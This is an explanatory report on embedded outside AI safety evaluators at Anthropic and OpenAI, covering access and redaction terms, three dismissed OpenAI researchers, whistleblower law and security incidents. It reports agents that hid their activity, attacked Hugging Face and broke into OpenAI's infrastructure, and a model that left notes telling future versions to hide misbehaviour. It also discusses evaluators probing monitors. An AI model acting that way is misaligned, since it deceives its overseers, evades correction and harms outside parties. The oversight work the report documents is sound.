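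Accounts differ on what METR is allowed to see. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design) are off limits. UA.News instead lists these among the categories that Anthropic may ask METR to remove from a report. Both could be true if METR comes across such material by accident. The difference matters most for architecture. If METR can read about a design but can't publish the details, it can still tell the public whether the design affects the risk. Otherwise, it has to rely on Anthropic's account.

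SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the first tier. After publishing a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. In the meantime, SecureBio, whose subject contained some of the most hazardous information, needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

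In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended, but the details of its access and reporting were still under discussion. According to Reuters, Anthropic said all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, though Reuters does not place Faculty in a tier. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

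Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected that six people with access to as many documents as an employee would spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. Still, the arrangement is much larger than an earlier exercise, described by METR in March, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

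### OpenAI's summer pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI had also run a short trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These physical controls were tighter than any Anthropic announced for METR.

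On 22 October, the pilot produced the first published results of embedded work at OpenAI. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell whether details were missing for brevity or because OpenAI had redacted them. Both organisations expected greater transparency in future.

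On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations for a first phase of embedded assessments. The company's post, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Each assessor gets what its evaluation needs, so the work and the terms vary:

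- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **Goodfire** specializes in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
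- **Transluce** will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on release.

Goodfire's task looks the least like an outside audit. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this seemed a lot like contract work. Goodfire might still make the models safer, but the public should not expect Goodfire to judge the models.

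METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. It can set its own priorities and run its own searches and experiments within the selected training run and the agreed access, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and OpenAI's monitoring data. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's October proposal for such assessments. The scope of the monitoring assessment was still under discussion.

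Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo and Goodfire will be paid. METR and Transluce will not, though they may accept credits for computing power or model use. Infobae also reports that the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security for the OpenAI Foundation's board, can read the full reports and speak directly with the assessors. The committee could therefore see the evidence behind a finding even if OpenAI's management had kept it from the public.

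### Apollo's terms, step by step

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training and safeguards meant to control it or its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

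Apollo and OpenAI first agree on four claims to test: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI then provides material relevant to those claims, including code, training datasets, results of training runs with the rewards and available reasoning, and the ability to question intermediate versions of models. But access covers only the agreed models, periods and questions. This limit is most serious for the claim about internal use, because one clear incident would disprove it. If Apollo finds no subversion in one month's records, it still has no direct evidence about the next month.

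Even within the agreed scope, OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may have trouble enforcing this promise, since a document can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and OpenAI decides which reason to give.

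The researchers can speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, and can suggest others. If someone who isn't authorized approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This prevents an employee from casually disclosing an unrelated secret. It also means an employee can't safely raise a concern with Apollo in private.

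Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week of training. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and report that. If the records fell outside the agreed material, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

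The rule also has some merit for readers, because the engineer might be mistaken. But it lets the company decide whether to confirm a fact it may prefer to leave unconfirmed, and a request for an attestation could reveal who had been talking. The public would learn more from a refusal if Apollo could describe the request precisely. For example, "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring" would be more useful if it included the model and the week.

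Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will cover its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, explicitly including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Infobae and UA.News both report that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo makes public, which suggests that Apollo may not be free to refuse these requests. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

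| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with internal systems roughly as open to them as to Anthropic's risk assessors | Six people for four months, with material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI authorizes the employees; Apollo may suggest others |
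| Equipment | Anthropic laptops and office space | Tools and computing power for independent tests; in the summer pilot, OpenAI devices that stayed on site |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrowly defined categories | OpenAI can seek it for confidential information, including the evidence for a finding |
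| Publication | METR needs no approval for its findings | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs an attestation or independent evidence for what employees say |
| Disclosure of limits | METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the text | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and report a refused attestation |

### When redaction removes the evidence

Apollo had published neither of its reports when OpenAI announced the agreement, but METR's November study of the pace of Anthropic's progress shows how broad redaction rights can affect a report. Anthropic treats that study as separate from its embedded-evaluator scheme. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of the data it received, which included scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, internal surveys and about 15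 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld other relevant information that it judged too sensitive.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. METR could still disclose its level of access, that material had been redacted, and whether its findings depended on that material.

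The public version reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain of its broader estimate, a rough doubling, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. Readers can't check the bottleneck analysis because Anthropic redacted it. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

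METR therefore could not reassure readers about the redactions, although it had done so for the sabotage reports. It could tell readers that the hidden evidence mattered, but this was no substitute for letting them see it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He also said that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently, and that many of them matched his own.

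McCandlish has a point, because if faster progress is dangerous, instructions for achieving it are an information hazard even though they contain nothing about weapons. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors shortly before a planned share offering, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision to redact. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would at least let someone Anthropic had not chosen see the evidence.

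METR's access still produced information that Anthropic had not published. METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report, along with other non-public data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have reached this judgement from the public version, and METR could publish it without revealing the figures behind it.

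### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's November programme concerned chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought talking to employees was important because it helps evaluators find their blind spots.

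Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but thought the terms clearly fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the programme as part of its commitments under the vaguer White House Accord.

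OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it had a process for providing statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

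OpenAI's narrower terms are defensible on security grounds. An evaluator who has no access to the company's Slack can't leak it, and neither can an intruder who steals that evaluator's password. But a company that selects the documents, models and interviewees is likely to leave out whatever it has failed to notice, even when acting in good faith. Under its terms for METR, Anthropic accepts a greater risk of leaks in return for a better chance of finding what it has missed.

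Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety researchers the company later dismissed. He called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if the auditors had that access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

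## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The company accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. They say they kept its secrets and that talking to outside safety researchers was part of their work. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, so outsiders can't tell whether it caught a leak or punished people for doing their jobs.

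### METR's access after the Hugging Face breach

Korbak was the Hugging Face investigators' main technical contact at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what the investigators could see. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards and a later episode in which the agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the later episode was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

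The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They had no direct access to the relevant data on the company's systems, so they had to ask employees for datasets and explanations of how the company had compiled them. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during their six days on site, and METR described the researchers as forthcoming.

The explanations mattered because the early data was incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work and then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. METR tested this set by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant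 activity. It then invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR estimated that the agents in the final collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

Confidential text also left the building on 1 August, when OpenAI sent the team's half-finished draft and supporting material to the team's own accounts, and the team edited the draft elsewhere. Several rounds of drafts and comments followed. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets so that readers could tell paraphrases from quotations.

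OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much to show outside groups. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to make sure these groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, reports both positions and is the fullest public account of the dismissals.

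### The proposal, the news story and the phones

Balesni's contact with outsiders concerned a different subject, the monitoring of models' chains of thought. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, he and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, arguing that developers should preserve their ability to do this monitoring. By summer 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

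By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had shared it with Greenblatt, without revealing company secrets, after OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki publicly called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspect and wanted to read the messages the three had exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential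 information and says he never shares such information with reporters.

About a week later, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The exact date is uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives 1 October, but the news also became public that day, and the Journal story gives no date.

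### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 1 October 2026). The company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI described misconduct beyond that.

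The company's research leaders published a longer note on 9 October, after the three researchers had posted an open letter. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the note in full. The leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which implies that they did not regard the researchers' conduct as such a mistake.

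An employer can have decent reasons for keeping a personnel matter private, since a detailed accusation could invite a lawsuit and a precise description of a leaked secret might leak it again. But OpenAI could have named a broad category of information, such as model designs or unreleased test results, with little risk of either. Mowshowitz accepts that there may be good legal and practical reasons for the silence, but thinks OpenAI's record makes outsiders reasonably suspicious of vague explanations.

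### The researchers' account

The three researchers each say they were given a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to mean leaking intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied it and publicly invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns. He said he expected no reply because he believed the stated reason was a pretext.

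In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

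In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, the three denied being the source for The Information. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also wrote that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. They described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies written during it. They said Korbak had believed he was following those policies, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

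The researchers' account is more specific than OpenAI's, and parts of it are easy to confirm. METR was in the building at the company's invitation, and Korbak was its contact. But the most important parts depend on the researchers' word. The public has only Balesni's description of the permission he received, and an employee may sincerely believe a document contains no secrets when it does. All three also have an interest in how others see their dismissals.

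### Where the report of disappearing messages comes from

Several outlets reported in late October that OpenAI had fired the researchers over Signal chats. The earliest source is the Journal story in Hindustan Times, by Maxwell Zeff, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin. They reported that security officers who examined the phones saw that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. The Free Press Journal and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* relayed this story, so they do not independently confirm it. The Hans India also said the original report did not reveal whom the researchers had been writing to, but the Journal had named Greenblatt.

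Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. A spokeswoman confirmed that the company had not approved Signal, but said that its use wasn't the only reason. Korbak told the Journal that he had written to Greenblatt on both Signal and OpenAI's own Slack, and called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

He has a point, since a thief who steals a phone can't read deleted messages. But investigators can't read them either, and the messages might have shown that Korbak discussed only missing transcripts. Their absence doesn't prove a leak, but it deprives both sides of evidence. A conversation on Slack would normally leave OpenAI with a record.

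Nobody has publicly established whether the researchers passed on any confidential information, what it was, or whether it reached The Information. It is also unclear whether OpenAI accuses all three of the same conduct and whether it told them about the wider breach of trust it mentioned on 9 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, summarizing the Journal's first story, notes that the newspaper had not connected the firings to the METR investigation. Korbak connects the two, but OpenAI has not confirmed the connection.

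### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over an alleged leak once before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the firings followed an internal investigation. Here too, the first reports did not make clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

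Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that future AI would require, removed what he considered sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He suspected other motives, because he had written a memo criticizing OpenAI's security and had refused to sign a staff letter calling on the board to resign. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary from that month, cautions that this was only one side of the story and notes that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

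In July 2024, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security. Her published remarks did not address the document itself, so his account of its contents remains the only detailed one.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they sent a draft to outside experts after taking out the secrets themselves, but OpenAI told them different things afterwards. Aschenbrenner says the company identified the document and even the line, which let outsiders judge whether it deserved protection. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. That is speculation, but a company does have a reason to be vague if it expects criticism for a specific explanation.

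### How review work becomes an alleged leak

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, asks an engineer to help a visiting evaluator, who wants to know why some of Heron's transcripts stop halfway. To answer honestly, the engineer has to mention a memory limit, which is a detail of Heron's design. The engineer's manager would call this helping with the review, but Calder's security team, which has been told to protect the design, could call it a leak. If nobody has written down which of them is right, the engineer will find out whether the answer was allowed only after giving it.

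OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem because Greenblatt was both an investigator it had admitted to its offices and an outside campaigner on how companies should design their models. Permission to discuss the transcripts with him would not automatically cover Astra's architecture. A workable rule therefore has to specify which subjects may be discussed, with whom, and who can grant permission. Balesni says he had support from executives and board members, but a company might reserve such decisions for its lawyers or security staff, in which case it has to tell the executives too.

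The rule would need to specify who checks a document before it is shared. Authors who remove confidential details from their own documents may miss something that a specialist on another team would recognize, and they can't easily prove afterwards that they were careful. A second reader can approve the exact version and keep a copy. METR's visits lasted only about two days each, so someone would have to be available to decide within hours.

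Employees also need an approved channel that still works after the evaluators leave. If the company wants a record of conversations, then before the work starts it should forbid disappearing messages and offer something as convenient as Signal. The rule should distinguish a mistake that an employee reports promptly from one they conceal, and the company should give anyone accused of breaking the rule the specific allegation in writing.

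Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR except in a few categories, which shows that such a rule can be short. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic excludes model architectures because it considers them especially likely to leak. A rule with that exception would not have resolved Balesni's difficulty, because his proposal was about architectures, some of which he believed would make models harder to monitor. An employee who can't discuss a design with an outside expert can't easily get a second opinion on whether it is dangerous.

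The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November partly met this request, at least for conversations with those assessors. In the meantime, Korbak said, former colleagues had told him that they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This evidence is second-hand, but one would expect such fear among people who had seen OpenAI dismiss three colleagues without a public explanation.

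### What whistleblower law protects

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in late October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Their letter creates no legal protection, and an employee in California would have to rely mainly on state law, including SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also requires developers to file certain safety information.

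SB 53 protects employees whose responsibilities include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

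The employee may take this information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

A private evaluator such as METR is not on the list. Korbak needed no whistleblower protection for anything OpenAI authorized him to tell METR, and SB 53 would not protect an unauthorized conversation merely because METR works on safety. Balesni's discussions with executives are closer to what the act covers, since some of those executives may have had authority over him. He would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that the designs posed a danger of the required severity, and a general worry about losing the ability to monitor models might not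 be enough.

The act would be more useful to a dismissed employee in court. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The statement OpenAI gave the press would not meet that standard.

Two other American laws cover some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of law, but again only if they report to public bodies or to people with authority inside the company. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets someone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who isn't sure whether a concern qualifies can therefore show the evidence to a lawyer first.

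The European Union's AI Office has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. People with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish, and the office can send them questions through it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the act. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may report inside the company or directly to an authority.

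The directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Giving a document to METR in confidence would be neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. It could count as an internal report if the company had hired METR to run its reporting channel, which the directive permits. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it would probably be of little help to the three OpenAI researchers, whom a Californian company dismissed in San Francisco.

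Evaluators have uneven protection. SB 53 covers employees, so a METR researcher working inside OpenAI could not rely on it after reporting a danger there. The EU directive also covers contractors and people working under them, though it is uncertain whether an unpaid assessor would qualify. An OpenAI employee who believes the evaluators have missed something serious, but has no permission to tell them, is legally safer reporting it to the Attorney General than to the evaluators, even if the evaluators would understand the problem sooner.

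## Intrusions and accidental exposure at developers and evaluators

OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers was about what employees chose to tell people they knew. Developers and evaluators have also lost or nearly lost control of confidential material through stolen keys, wrong settings and test systems with an open connection to the internet. Most of these incidents involved a model, a credential or technical details. Outsiders have confirmed reading the conclusions of an evaluation in only one of them.

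A company can cancel a stolen access key within minutes, whereas it can't undo the leak of a test result. Until the company cancels the key, however, someone who holds it may be able to use a dangerous model to cause harm that an evaluation report only describes.

| Incident | What outsiders reached | Evaluation findings | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Employees' posts about the design of its technology | None reported | Not publicly known |
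| Anthropic's publishing system, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Yes, in summary: test results and a judgement of cyber risk | Outside researchers and a journalist |
| Claude Mythos Preview at a supplier, April 2026 | Reportedly, use of the model | None reported | Bloomberg |
| A METR researcher's server, March 2026 | A key to public models | None | METR, after weeks of misuse |
| METR's public transcript viewer, May 2026 | Nothing confidential, METR believes | Within reach, but METR believes nobody took them | An independent security researcher |
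| Cyber test at Britain's AI Security Institute, July 2026 | No leak reported; agents acted against outsiders | None reported | The institute's security team |
| Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | No private data, according to Epoch AI | Agents looked for them without success | Epoch AI |

### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In July 2024, The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the incident, reported that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology (Fox Business, *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*). The hacker took details of how OpenAI designs its technology from employees' posts but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models (Jackson, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024). Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting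 in April 2023 and also informed the board, but the public did not learn of the breach until more than a year later.

OpenAI did not alert the FBI or other law enforcement, according to Fortune (2024), and the hacker had no suspected link to a foreign government. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner to write a memo to the board about the company's security. There is no confirmed public account of how the hacker got in or what OpenAI changed afterwards.

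Nobody has reported that the forum contained evaluation findings, but reviewers discuss reports on similar platforms. During Anthropic's pilot, for example, METR discussed redacted material with the company's staff in a shared Slack channel. A reviewer who asks whether a sentence is accurate will often quote it. Calder, the invented developer, could keep Heron's report in a locked folder and still expose the weakness in its filter if two reviewers argued about the report on the company forum.

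### The Mythos draft in Anthropic's publishing system

On 26 March 2026, the reporter Beatrice Nolan told Anthropic that anyone could download unpublished files from the system it used to manage its website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. The website didn't link to the unpublished files, but anyone who knew how to query the central store that held them could retrieve them without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the files for Fortune, found close to 3,000 that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages.

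Many of the exposed files were old banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet made public. According to the draft, Mythos had "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). The draft also described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and included a plan to give organizations early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

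Anthropic blocked public access to the store after Nolan's warning. It blamed human error in configuring the system and said its own AI tools were not involved. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That list omits evaluation findings, which the Mythos draft contained.

The findings were brief, and Nolan's account of the draft mentions no test questions, transcripts or methods. The Frontier Model Forum would normally put summary scores and an overall level of risk in its public tier anyway. Anthropic announced a limited release of Mythos the following month, so its main loss was control over the timing. The harm would have been much greater if someone had uploaded a full risk report to the same store, intending to redact it there. Removing sensitive passages before a document enters a publishing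 system avoids that danger, whatever the system's default setting.

An obscure address also offers less protection than it once did. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can search large collections of public files and spot naming patterns that a person might miss.

Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, which Nolan (2026) put at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. A competitor might learn something from the code, but the release exposed a product rather than an evaluation.

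### Reported access to Mythos through a supplier

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized people was using Claude Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had released to selected organizations. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its suppliers' systems. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the supplier's environment.

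The remaining details come from Bloomberg. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said that the group, which met in a private online forum, gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model but can't establish what it did with the model at other times.

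One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. This resembles the inference route, since an earlier leak from one supplier helped the group use its access at another. Anthropic could not have prevented this by protecting only its own computers.

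There is no report that the group read Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos. But a person who can use a model can run their own tests and may not need the developer's results. If strangers could use the version of Heron that never refuses, they could ask it the virology questions themselves. Calder would gain little from guarding the transcripts if a contractor's account gave such strangers access to the model.

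### METR's stolen key

Evaluators can hold unreleased models' outputs, passwords and trade secrets from several competing developers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considered near-misses. To explain them, it divided its data into four categories:

- **Published data**, such as transcripts and results that METR has released.
- **Generic model access**, meaning unpublished results from public models and the keys for using those models.
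- **Sensitive model access**, which includes results from private models, reasoning that developers hide from ordinary users, and keys to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards.
- **Highly sensitive information**, such as model architectures, training methods, release dates and developers' internal incidents.

METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers and lets researchers work more freely with the first two.

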